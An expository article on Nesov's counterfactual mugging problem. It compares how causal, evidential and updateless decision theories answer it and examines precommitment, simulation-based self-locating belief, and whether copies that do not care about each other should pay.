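# Counterfactual mugging when the agents do not care about each other: precommitment and self-locating belief

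## What is counterfactual mugging, and what reasons are there to pay?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose. Vladimir Nesov posed it in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum, and decision theorists have since used it to compare accounts of rational choice. In it, an agent would profit from being the kind of agent that makes a certain payment, but hears of the offer only when it can no longer get the profit.

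In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a being called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what you would have done in a situation that never arose, and you know that Omega is perfectly honest. Your answer affects nothing else in the world.

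Nesov adds stipulations that rule out some easy reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you cannot pay in the hope of doing better next time. You knew nothing of the game until the coin had landed, so you had no chance to bind yourself in advance. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Nesov therefore has the coin land the same way in almost all branches, and supposes that you do not care about the few in which it lands differently, so there is no large population of real people elsewhere collecting $10,000.

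These conditions matter because everyday versions of the problem tend to bring in other motives. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined a friend, Bob, who spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, picks the wrong one, and asks you to pay him back. Another reader felt that you owe him the money. But you also have a friendship with Bob to look after, as a third reader pointed out, and you have none with Omega.

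### Before the toss and after it

Take the offer first from before the toss. Someone who would pay after tails stands to gain $10,000 with probability one half and to lose $100 with probability one half:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so refusing is worth $0. When Omega asks for the money, the coin has already landed tails. Heads now has probability zero, so the same formula gives 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100 for paying, against $0 for refusing. Only the probabilities have changed. Nesov asks whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

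An agent updates when it replaces its earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what it has learned. An ex ante judgement is one made before the toss, or before an agent learns its situation. The $4,950 is the ex ante value of a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions.

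Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to do something you may later not want to do. Nesov describes how someone with warning could do this by signing a contract with a third party, although nobody has signed one in the actual problem. Under the contract, you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. After tails, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even someone who considers only future consequences will pay.

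Paying is worth $4,950 from the standpoint of someone who knows about Omega's game but not how the coin landed. Nobody in the story is ever in that position, because you learn both at once. For this reason, one commenter objected that what you would do when mugged is a separate question from what you would commit to if somebody told you about the toss beforehand.

The ex ante value of paying also depends on who else one expects to meet. Another commenter invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, then with Nesov's amounts, payers come out ahead only when (1 − p) × $4,950 is greater than p × $10,000, which requires p to be below about one third. The usual reply is that the problem stipulates Omega's presence. That seems a fair reading of Nesov, but it means that someone judging ex ante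 takes into account that Omega is here while ignoring that the coin landed tails.

### What three decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write this as maximising E[U | do(D = d), Obs], the expected utility U of intervening to set the decision D to d, given the agent's observations. After tails, paying causes only the loss of $100, so a CDT agent refuses.

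Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The formula replaces the intervention with ordinary conditioning, E[U | D = d, Obs]. Paying would be good evidence that Omega would have paid the agent after heads, but an EDT agent who has heard "tails" knows that its money doesn't depend on that, so it also refuses.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that is best by its earlier probabilities, even after learning more. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) and used counterfactual mugging as the first example, with heads and tails swapped. Dai's agent starts with $100. In Nesov's labelling, a payer finishes with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050, while a refuser finishes with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950, so the UDT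 agent pays. By the same arithmetic, the agent should pay even if Omega is fallible, provided that being a payer raises the chance of Omega predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

MacDermott and colleagues show that getting this result from CDT or EDT takes two changes. The agent has to evaluate its decision rule instead of its single act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that compares whole policies after updating on "tails" still finds that paying is worth −$100. An agent that ignores the observation but still chooses acts one at a time can fail in another way. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and is offered $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made after the other result. An agent that picks each act separately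 may settle on $10 because it expects its counterpart to do the same, while one that picks a single policy for both results always takes $20.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay when Omega asks, yet both would have agreed to pay if someone had approached them early enough. abramdemski and JoshuaFox call this dynamic inconsistency and explain how early each agent must be approached. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the copy. A CDT agent will commit before the scan, because the commitment then affects what the copy does. After the scan it will refuse, even if it hasn't yet learned how the coin landed, because it can no longer affect the copy. An EDT agent that takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice will commit at any point until it learns the result of the toss.

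### Not knowing which one you are

The conclusion that CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay assumes that the agent gives no probability to being the copy that Omega is running, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox state in a footnote. Without that assumption, the problem involves self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is rather than about what the world is like.

The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole arrangement. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

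Halfing keeps each possible world's earlier probability, so heads stays at 1/2 and the other half is split between Monday and Tuesday in the tails world. Thirding weights each world by how many instances of the agent in it share her evidence. Beauty wakes with the same evidence once after heads and twice after tails, so heads gets 1/3. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets aside the dispute about probabilities and asks what Beauty should do. He finds that the answer depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

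### Three reasons that people run together

Many people who would pay Omega say that they would have committed to it beforehand. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a general rule: you should take an action if your past self, knowing the game and sharing your present preferences, would have precommitted to it. The unsigned forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls this "cooperating with your past self". Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) for a related problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to leaving the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance. An agent who leaves the $1,000 gets the million it can see, whereas someone who pays Omega gets nothing,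 so paying is harder to justify by appeal to a commitment that was never made. One sceptic in Nesov's thread objected that you can precommit only before the coin is flipped.

The argument from commitment also applies without a being like Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating his true probability, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If Alice shows a low card, Bob states zero and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always states one half and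 she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding every card. Once she holds a low card, however, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing.

Others would pay because they think they may be the simulation. If Omega predicts by running a copy of you, the copy also hears that the coin landed tails, and it can't tell from its experience that it is a copy. So anyone who hears "tails" should give some probability to being the copy, whose answer decides whether the real person gets $10,000. A CDT agent can pay for this reason without appealing to commitments. The forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that if Omega tells a copy that the coin has landed tails when it has not, Omega is no longer strictly honest. A prediction also doesn't have to involve a copy with experiences. One commenter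 in Nesov's thread suggested that Omega might only need to check which decision theory you follow.

The third reason is concern for the person in the other branch. If the coin lands heads, somebody with your name and history receives $10,000 if and only if you are a payer, and you may want that person to have it. If you give heads and tails equal weight, you should pay whenever a dollar in that branch matters more to you than a cent in this one. Nesov's many-worlds stipulation seems designed to rule out this reason, but it rules out only concern for people who exist. As *Disentangling four motivations* notes, somebody might have preferences about a counterfactual world without believing that it is real. An EDT agent with such preferences pays without changing its decision theory, but an orthodox CDT agent still refuses because its payment has no effect on the other branch.

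### Why the original problem cannot separate them

In Nesov's problem, all of these considerations favour paying. The earlier self who would have committed, the copy that Omega may be running and the person who wins if the coin lands heads are all you, or nearly so, and they all want you to have more money. So when someone pays, we learn very little about which consideration persuaded them, and they may not know either.

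Other versions of the story partly separate the reasons. In the card game, Bob is a man in the next room who knows Alice well. Alice has no serious reason to think that she exists only in his head, so the simulation reason doesn't apply, but the game doesn't separate her interest in a commitment from her concern for the Alice who draws a high card. *Disentangling four motivations* considers agents that are "born into" the problem and so had no earlier chance to adopt a policy. They have no actual commitment to honor, but the other two reasons can still apply.

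Removing mutual concern promises a sharper test. Suppose that each agent wants money only for itself and puts no value at all on a dollar that goes to another agent or copy. Concern for the person in the other branch is then gone by stipulation. The simulation reason seems to go with it, since a copy that pays would be winning $10,000 for somebody it cares nothing about. The same post has a small example: an agent wants paperclips, and Omega makes its prediction by simulating a version of the agent that wants staplers. Both run the same decision procedure, but neither has any wish to benefit the other. (The post adds that this mainly troubles CDT agents.)

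A thoroughly selfish person who hears of the game before the toss would still sign the contract, because the bet is worth $4,950. But this person cares about two possible successors, the one who will hear "heads" and the one who will hear "tails", and the stipulation turns those two into strangers. So if paying remains the right answer among agents who do not care about each other, that does not by itself show that commitment was the real reason to pay.

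## Does the chance of being Omega's simulation give a reason to pay?

If Omega predicts you by running a copy of you, then when you hear "tails", you may be that copy. How much this matters depends on the details, so suppose Omega runs one simulation when the coin lands heads and none when it lands tails.

A real listener who pays loses $100 and achieves nothing, while a simulated listener who pays loses only simulated money and causes the real person to receive $10,000. Omega asks exactly one listener after each coin result, so halfers and thirders both assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation.

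A CDT agent can accept all of this, because the simulation's act comes before Omega's payment and causes it. The argument predates Nesov's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, find it in work on Newcomb's problem by Scott Aaronson (2005) and Radford Neal (2006), among others. Newcomb's problem is the two-box problem described earlier, except that the box that may hold the million is opaque. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes. But if you have an even chance of being the predictor's simulation, taking only the opaque box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

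This sum counts the real person's million as a gain to the simulation. To see how much depends on that, let c be the care weight, the value that an agent puts on a dollar going to another agent or copy, relative to a dollar of its own. Simulated money buys nothing, so treat the simulation's $100 as worthless. Paying Omega is then worth

0.5 × $10,000c − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000c − $50

If an agent cares about the real person as much as about itself (c = 1), paying is worth $4,950, the same as its value before the toss. The value falls to zero at c = 0.01, so an agent that would not give up a cent of its own to get the other person a dollar should refuse. At c = 0, paying is worth −$50, because the agent gains nothing if it is the simulation and loses $100 if it is real.

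One forum commenter asked why the chance of being the simulation should be 1/2 and not 1% or 99%. If that chance is q, the expected value of paying is $10,000cq − $100(1 − q). An agent with full care (c = 1) should pay whenever q is above 1/101. If the agent has no care (c = 0), the first term vanishes and paying loses money at every q below 1. A rule for self-locating belief can't change this, because it only determines q.

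Changing the details of the story moves the threshold a little. A simulation might mind losing its simulated $100 as much as a real person minds losing real money, which makes paying worth $5,000c − $100 and doubles the threshold to two cents on the dollar. Or Omega might run the simulation before it tosses the coin, so that a simulation exists whichever way the coin lands. The agent could then be simulated before heads, simulated before tails, or real after tails. Thirding gives each position a probability of 1/3, and the threshold stays at one cent. Halfing gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the threshold drops to half a cent. At c = 0, the agent still refuses in all these versions.

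Someone on the same forum asked a defender of the argument why a simulation should care what happens to the real person. He answered that "what is best for me" ought to mean what is best for people with my identity, and he accepted that this changes the agent's goals. The argument therefore needs a premise about what the agent wants, as well as the premise that the agent might be a simulation.

### What if Omega runs many simulations?

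Halfers and thirders agree when Omega runs a single simulation. They disagree if Omega runs k simulations after heads, picks one at random, and pays the real person $10,000 if that simulation paid. Each simulation that pays then raises the real person's chance of the prize by only 1/k, which is worth $10,000/k to an agent who cares fully about the real person (c = 1).

A thirder counts k simulations after heads and one real person after tails, all equally likely. The chance of being some simulation or other is k/(k + 1), and paying is worth

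k/(k + 1) × $10,000/k − 1/(k + 1) × $100 = $9,900/(k + 1)

This is positive however large k is. A halfer keeps heads at 1/2 and splits that half among the k simulations, so paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000/k − 1/2 × $100 = $5,000/k − $50

which is negative once k exceeds 100. Meanwhile the ex ante value of being a payer has not changed. If every simulation pays, it makes no difference which one Omega picks.

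| Simulations after heads | Value of paying, thirding | Value of paying, halfing | Ex ante value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $900 | $450 | $4,950 |
| 100 | $98 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 1,000 | $10 | −$45 | $4,950 |

A CDT halfer will therefore refuse an Omega that runs a thousand simulations, though before the toss it would have paid a good deal to stop itself from refusing. The thirder's figures also shrink as k grows, but only because she values one payment at a time. Omega asks (k + 1)/2 listeners on average, so the expected total is (k + 1)/2 × $9,900/(k + 1), which is $4,950 again. With care weight c, paying is worth ($10,000c − $100)/(k + 1) to a thirder, so she needs c above 0.01 for every k, whereas a halfer needs c above k/100.

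The agreement between thirding and the ex ante value is an instance of a general result. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, studied betting games built on the Sleeping Beauty problem ("de se" means self-locating). He calls a game additive if what Beauty does on one waking does not change how often she wakes or what she knows later, and the effect of each act on her total payout does not depend on her other acts. A thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante expected payout in every additive game, but a halfer who follows CDT fails to do so in some.

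Conitzer's proof rearranges a sum. A thirder's credence in a waking is proportional to the earlier probability of the coin result that leads to it, so she weights the effects of her act by those probabilities. The ex ante total uses the same weights, so the same act is best by both calculations. A halfer divides the probability of a coin result among all the wakings it leads to, so she gives too little weight to each act in a world where she acts many times. The game with k simulations meets Conitzer's conditions because each simulation's payment adds $10,000/k to the expected prize, whatever the others do.

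This result holds for CDT, but EDT reverses it. An EDT agent takes its own payment as evidence that all k simulations pay. If it is a halfer, it values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 for every k. If it is a thirder, it counts the whole prize once for each simulation and can pay when it shouldn't. In a forum commenter's example, Omega asks for $101 after tails and gives only $100 after heads, but runs two simulations. The chance of being a simulation is 2/3, so paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. In fact, payers lose 50 cents a game on average. If Omega picks one of the two simulations at random, each controls only half the prize, and the correct causal sum is 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of 33 cents.

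Suppose, however, that Omega gives the $100 only if both simulations pay, so the game is no longer additive. A simulation that expects the other to pay controls the whole $100, so an agent that uses CDT with thirding and expects to pay finds paying worth $33, and pays. If the agent expects to refuse, it finds that paying alone achieves nothing, and refuses. Both expectations are self-confirming, so even CDT with thirding can lead an agent to pay, although only refusing is best ex ante.

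Conitzer gives a starker example that involves no coin. Beauty wakes three times, without remembering any earlier waking, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if she does so twice, and $100 if she does so three times. If she assumes that she does the same thing on the other two wakings, pressing Right now gains her $100 whether she presses Left or Right on those. So she always presses Right, and leaves with $100 when she could have had $200. Nobody disputes her credences, which are 1/3 for each day. Conitzer infers that a poor payout can come from a failure to coordinate with oneself and need not discredit the beliefs behind it. He also does not think his result on additive games settles the dispute between halfers and thirders.

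For games that are not additive, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a weaker guarantee in 1997. They studied imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it once knew, and their best-known example is the absent-minded driver. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the driver passes up to three identical intersections and can't remember whether he has passed any before. He gets 6 if he continues at the first two and exits at the third, and nothing otherwise. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3.

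If the driver follows that policy, he reaches the three intersections with probabilities 1, 2/3 and 4/9. When he is at an intersection and expects to follow it, thirding therefore gives him credences of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19 for where he is. Compared with exiting, continuing gains him 4/3 on average at the first intersection and 2 at the second, but loses him 6 at the third. Weighted by his credences, the gains and the loss cancel, so he has no causal reason to depart from the policy that was best before he set out.

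A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by acting otherwise now. As Cooper and colleagues restate their result, Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent who uses thirding. But a ratifiable policy need not be ex ante optimal. A driver who expects to exit at every intersection gains nothing by continuing once, so he can stick to that policy even though its payoff is zero.

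### How far can simulations stand in for predictions?

Few predictors run exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT, with suitable self-locating beliefs, can still reach the ex ante best policy when the prediction depends on the agent in some looser way. They define "best" as EDT does, counting everything that varies with the policy, whether or not the policy causes it.

It is sometimes easy to redescribe an imperfect predictor as one that simulates you only some of the time. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time, you can picture it tossing a coin, deciding at random whether to fill the opaque box after heads, and simulating you after tails. The problem then has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A halfer puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, and a thirder puts it at 1/3.

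Their main example is harder. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both stay silent, 2 if both testify, 5 if she alone testifies and 0 if she alone stays silent. The police wake Theodora twice, without memory, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so on each waking with probability

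F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

F is what Cooper and colleagues call a dependence function, which gives the behaviour of part of the world for each policy the agent might have. This F would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. With two wakings, there are six simulations, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of them and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. Given these beliefs, her best policy ex ante, which is to stay silent about 88% of the time, is ratifiable. Always testifying is also ratifiable, as is staying silent about 36% of the time, her worst possible policy.

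An exact model of this sort exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients. For other cases Cooper and colleagues offer two looser constructions:

- If the function is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some series of ratifiable policies in those models then converges on the ex ante best policies of the real problem. Badly chosen approximations can make almost any other policy look acceptable too.
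- If the function is differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every point, the agent can use a model that is accurate only near the policy it expects to follow. A CDT agent compares single acts and needs to know only what a small departure would do. The price is an odd belief, namely that which simulations exist depends on its policy, though not causally.

They then drop the simulations and state a rule for credences directly, which they call generalised generalised thirding (ordinary thirding, extended to any number of situations, being "generalised thirding"). Thirding weights each position by the expected number of times that it occurs. The new rule multiplies that number by a second weight, ρ:

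credence in position s = ρ(s) × N(s) ÷ the sum of ρ × N over all positions

Here N(s) is the expected number of times that s occurs, and ρ(s) reflects how readily whatever acts at s changes its behaviour when the agent's policy shifts slightly. A second ingredient specifies what the agent's act would become if the agent were at s, since a half-reliable imitator does not simply repeat that act. Many choices of ρ are allowed for a given problem, but they all give the same verdicts. A policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any available act would raise its ex ante expected utility, so every ex ante best policy is ratifiable.

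The method fails when the prediction depends discontinuously on the policy. Cooper and colleagues give a counterexample in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance, however small, that you will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, abstaining 0 and poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink. Suppose you expect to follow it. If you are the real drinker, the wine is safe and drinking it gains you 1. If you are the predictor's model of you, your choice makes no difference, because nobody is going to drink. Drinking therefore looks better, and the best policy is not ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that any theory of self-locating belief has this problem if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, lets that copy's act follow the agent's choice, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur. Their positive results also assume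 that copies randomise independently of one another.

These difficulties do not arise in Nesov's problem, which has one simulation. The simulation is an exact copy, and someone who pays with probability p has an ex ante expectation of $4,950p. This is highest at p = 1, and paying with certainty is the only ratifiable policy.

That conclusion, however, assumes full care. Cooper and colleagues give the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, which it uses to judge its acts whatever position it is in. Dorothea is selfish in the everyday sense, since she doesn't care how long Theodora spends in prison. But even when she supposes that she is a simulation in Theodora's head, she tries to shorten the sentence of the Dorothea in the cell. Conitzer's games similarly have one total payout, which Beauty wants to maximise on every waking. If a simulation wants money only for itself, it and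 the real person no longer share a utility function, and neither theorem applies.

### Must Omega simulate anyone?

The argument so far assumes that Omega runs a simulation of you, or something equivalent. But Omega may be able to predict your choice without one, just as a chess player can foresee a beginner's reply without reproducing the beginner's thoughts. If you are sure that Omega predicts this way, then when you hear "tails" you know that you are the real agent, and a CDT agent refuses to pay. Simulation is plausible in some cases, though. Tewolde and colleagues mention developers who test an AI agent in simulation before they release it, so that the agent later acts in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test.

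A forum commenter invented a case that separates being simulated from being predicted. Omega predicts you without creating anybody who has experiences. But whenever you face this game and the coin lands heads, your friend Bill makes a copy of you and tells it that the coin landed tails. Bill has no money and no influence on Omega. When you hear "tails", you still have an even chance of being a simulation, as before. The question is whether Bill's copying gives you a reason to pay.

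The defender of the simulation argument said there is no reason to pay in this case. Bill's copy has no effect on what Omega does, so paying gains nothing if you are the copy and loses the money if you are real, for an average loss of $50 in Nesov's amounts. The inventor of the case replied that if you are Bill's copy, the coin landed heads, and since Omega is never wrong, your paying would make it certain that the real you gets the prize. An EDT agent reasons this way and, if it cares fully about the real agent, again values paying at $4,950. On a causal reading, the case shows that the chance of being a simulation gives you a reason to pay only if you might be the simulation whose behaviour Omega consults.

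Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument can do without literal simulations, because perhaps you should identify with any prediction that is sure to match your act, whatever it consists of. They argue that whether something counts as you ought to depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction gives the same answer as you do. On this view, you may be "in" Omega's forecast even if the forecast is a line of reasoning with no inner life. The obvious objection is that you can only be something with an inner life. A conclusion that Omega reaches from your personality profile doesn't hear anything, so someone who hears "tails" seems able to rule out being that conclusion.

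Cooper and colleagues knowingly stretch the notion of self-locating belief, because ordinary self-locating beliefs don't always lead a CDT agent to the ex ante best policy. Suppose twins choose alike but wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down at her shoes knows which twin she is. If she is a CDT agent with ordinary beliefs, she then goes back to testifying, even though the other twin will still do the same as she does. To follow the ex ante best policy, she must keep some credence in being the other twin, despite what she sees. Her credence then depends on how closely the other twin's behaviour follows her policy, and hardly at all on evidence about where she is. Cooper and colleagues don't let these credences depend on the payoffs, so an agent cannot choose its beliefs to suit each bet. But someone who wasn't already drawn to the ex ante best policy would have little reason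 to adopt these credences, so it is doubtful that they provide a separate reason to pay.

Identifying with the prediction also doesn't change the care weight, because a forecast in Omega's mind, like a simulation, can't spend $10,000. With an even chance of being the forecast, paying is again worth $5,000c − $50, and an agent that cares only about its own money should refuse.

In a second version of the Bill case, which involves no copy, a purely selfish agent may have a reason to pay. If the coin lands heads, Bill collects any winnings on your behalf, disguises himself perfectly as Omega, tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100. If you pay, he returns your money and gives you the $10,000. If you refuse, he has no winnings to give you, because Omega foresaw your refusal. If the coin lands tails, the real Omega asks for the $100. An EDT agent that cares about nobody else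 values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, since the person who pays would also receive any prize. (For a CDT agent, the value of paying depends on whether Bill would hold back winnings he already had.) Uncertainty about one's situation can thus lead a selfish agent to pay, provided the same agent would receive the prize. In the simulation argument, the prize goes to the original, and whether a simulation can count that as its own gain depends on what it means for the two not to care about each other.

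## What does it mean for copies not to care about each other?

Two copies can be exactly alike and still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong", and so would describe their loyalties in the same words but fight on opposite sides. Such preferences are indexical, which means they concern what happens to oneself and can't be restated as preferences about the world without specifying who one is. "I want the money" is an indexical preference, but "I want there to be more paperclips" is not, so copies who both want more paperclips have the same goal.

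Copies who each want the money for themselves do not care about each other. Not caring can mean at least three things, which have different consequences for Omega's offer.

Not caring about each other can mean that an agent gives no weight to other people in its own world. This rules out very little in Nesov's problem, where one person with your name exists after heads and one after tails. If Omega runs a simulation after heads, the simulation and the prizewinner share a world, so the simulation has no reason to win $10,000 for the prizewinner. But a real person who hears "tails" may still care about the prizewinner, who lives in the other branch and isn't competing with her for anything.

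An agent may instead be indifferent to worlds in which it does not exist. If you were alive before the toss, you exist whichever way the coin lands, so this indifference changes nothing. But suppose the coin decides which of two people comes into existence, and you exist only if it lands tails. Then you don't care what happens after heads. With the earlier probabilities, a promise to pay is worth −$50 to you, because you lose $100 half the time and never gain anything.

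Finally, an agent may care about all its possible successors until it learns which one it is, and then only about that one. Before the toss, this agent cares about both the person who will hear "heads" and the one who will hear "tails", so a promise to pay is worth $4,950. Once it has heard "tails", it cares only about the person who heard "tails", who would lose $100 by paying.

Only an agent whose concern narrows in this way is guaranteed to want to commit before the toss, because it can foresee that it will stop caring about the person who stands to gain. An agent that gives no weight to others in its own world may or may not want to commit, because that indifference doesn't determine whether it cares about people in other worlds. An agent that is indifferent to worlds without itself will not want to commit if the winner would be somebody else.

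### An agent whose concern narrows

Wei Dai describes such an agent in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post about how to design a selfish agent. The agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Dai supposes that it uses a form of UDT, so it still gives heads a weight of one half after hearing "tails". But it refuses to pay Omega, because the $10,000 would go to someone it no longer cares about, so paying is worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50. The loss of concern has the same effect on its choice as updating has on an ordinary agent's.

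Dai considers two other designs. The first agent maximises something it reads from its own perceptions, as does AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that no computer could run. Dai holds that this agent also refuses to pay Omega, although some commenters doubted that anyone could explain the problem to AIXI. The second agent has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of the person it is meant to benefit. Of the three agents, only this one would see no reason to redesign itself.

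Dai doubts that humans work that way, since we are not born with descriptions of ourselves in our brains. One commenter replied that a pointer is enough. "Me" picks out the right person much as an address stored in a computer's memory picks out the right data, as long as the address stays in that computer. But if someone copies you, each copy's "me" picks out a different person, so the reply doesn't help with these cases.

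A simpler example in the same discussion has no coin or predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy the two units, because either copy could be its future self. But the chooser, if it is still an egoist, will take the one unit for itself. The original egoist would therefore like to turn itself into some other kind of agent before it is copied. Both copies actually exist, so the conflict comes entirely from the change in whom the agent cares about.

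### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Much of Armstrong's argument about Sleeping Beauty concerns a variant known as the incubator. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum post, describes a version in which a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. It creates one person after heads and two after tails, in cells that nobody can tell apart from the inside. Each person may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The two traditional answers for how much to pay are 1/2 and 2/3 of a dollar, which match halfing and thirding.

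Armstrong's anthropic decision theory starts from things that halfers and thirders agree on: the ordinary probabilities of the coin, what the agents want, and the fact that identical copies choose alike. To these it adds three principles, which Armstrong lists from the most intuitive to the least:

- **Anthropic diachronic consistency.** An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences.
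- **Irrelevant outside details.** If two problems present identical agents with the same choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** If two situations allow the same combinations of choices, and each combination has the same utility for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both. Since copies choose alike, nobody has to consider a combination in which one copy buys and the other refuses.

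Take a Sleeping Beauty who wants money only for a cause that all her later selves will share. On Sunday, she considers a policy of buying the ticket at price x on every waking. After tails she would buy twice and gain 1 − x each time, and after heads she would buy once and lose x:

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

She therefore commits to buying at any price below 2/3. The people in the incubator had no Sunday when they could commit, but the principle of irrelevant outside details implies that they should act as though the machine had made them by copying an earlier Beauty, so they also buy below 2/3. Armstrong supports the principle by imagining that Beauty has forgotten her life before Monday. It seems she shouldn't pay to recover those memories while she decides about the ticket.

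An altruist who cares about the total welfare of all the copies does the same calculation and also buys the ticket at any price below 2/3. An altruist who cares about their average welfare counts the gain after tails only once, so buying the ticket is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x to her, and she buys at any price below 1/2.

The average-minded altruist will pay more if she also cares about people outside the experiment. With n outsiders, buying at a price of x dollars raises average welfare by 2(1 − x)/(n + 2) after tails and lowers it by x/(n + 1) after heads. The most she will pay is 50 cents with no outsiders, 57 cents with one and about 65 cents with ten, and it approaches two-thirds of a dollar as n grows. Armstrong likens this to a known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities can depend on which group of observers they count themselves among.

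### Jack and Roger

What selfish people should pay depends on who exists after heads. In a forum discussion of the incubator, the two possible people are called Jack and Roger; Armstrong calls them Sleeping Beauty and Snow White in the paper. Tails creates both of them, and heads creates one at random. There is therefore a 1/4 chance that only Jack exists, a 1/4 chance that only Roger exists, and a 1/2 chance that both exist.

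Suppose Jack is indifferent to worlds without Jack. He values the ticket at

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

and buys below 2/3. This is exactly half of what the ticket is worth to the altruist who adds up everyone's welfare, which is why they have the same limit.

But Jack could be selfish in another way. Whoever exists after heads is exactly like him, and he may see no difference between existing himself and having a perfect duplicate exist in his place. If so, he counts the loss after heads whether he or the duplicate bears it, so buying the ticket is worth 0.5 − x to him, and he buys only if the price x is below 1/2.

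| Who exists | Probability | Altruist who adds | Altruist who averages | Jack, indifferent to worlds without him | Jack, who cares about a lone duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Jack | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Only Roger | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Both | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Buys below | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

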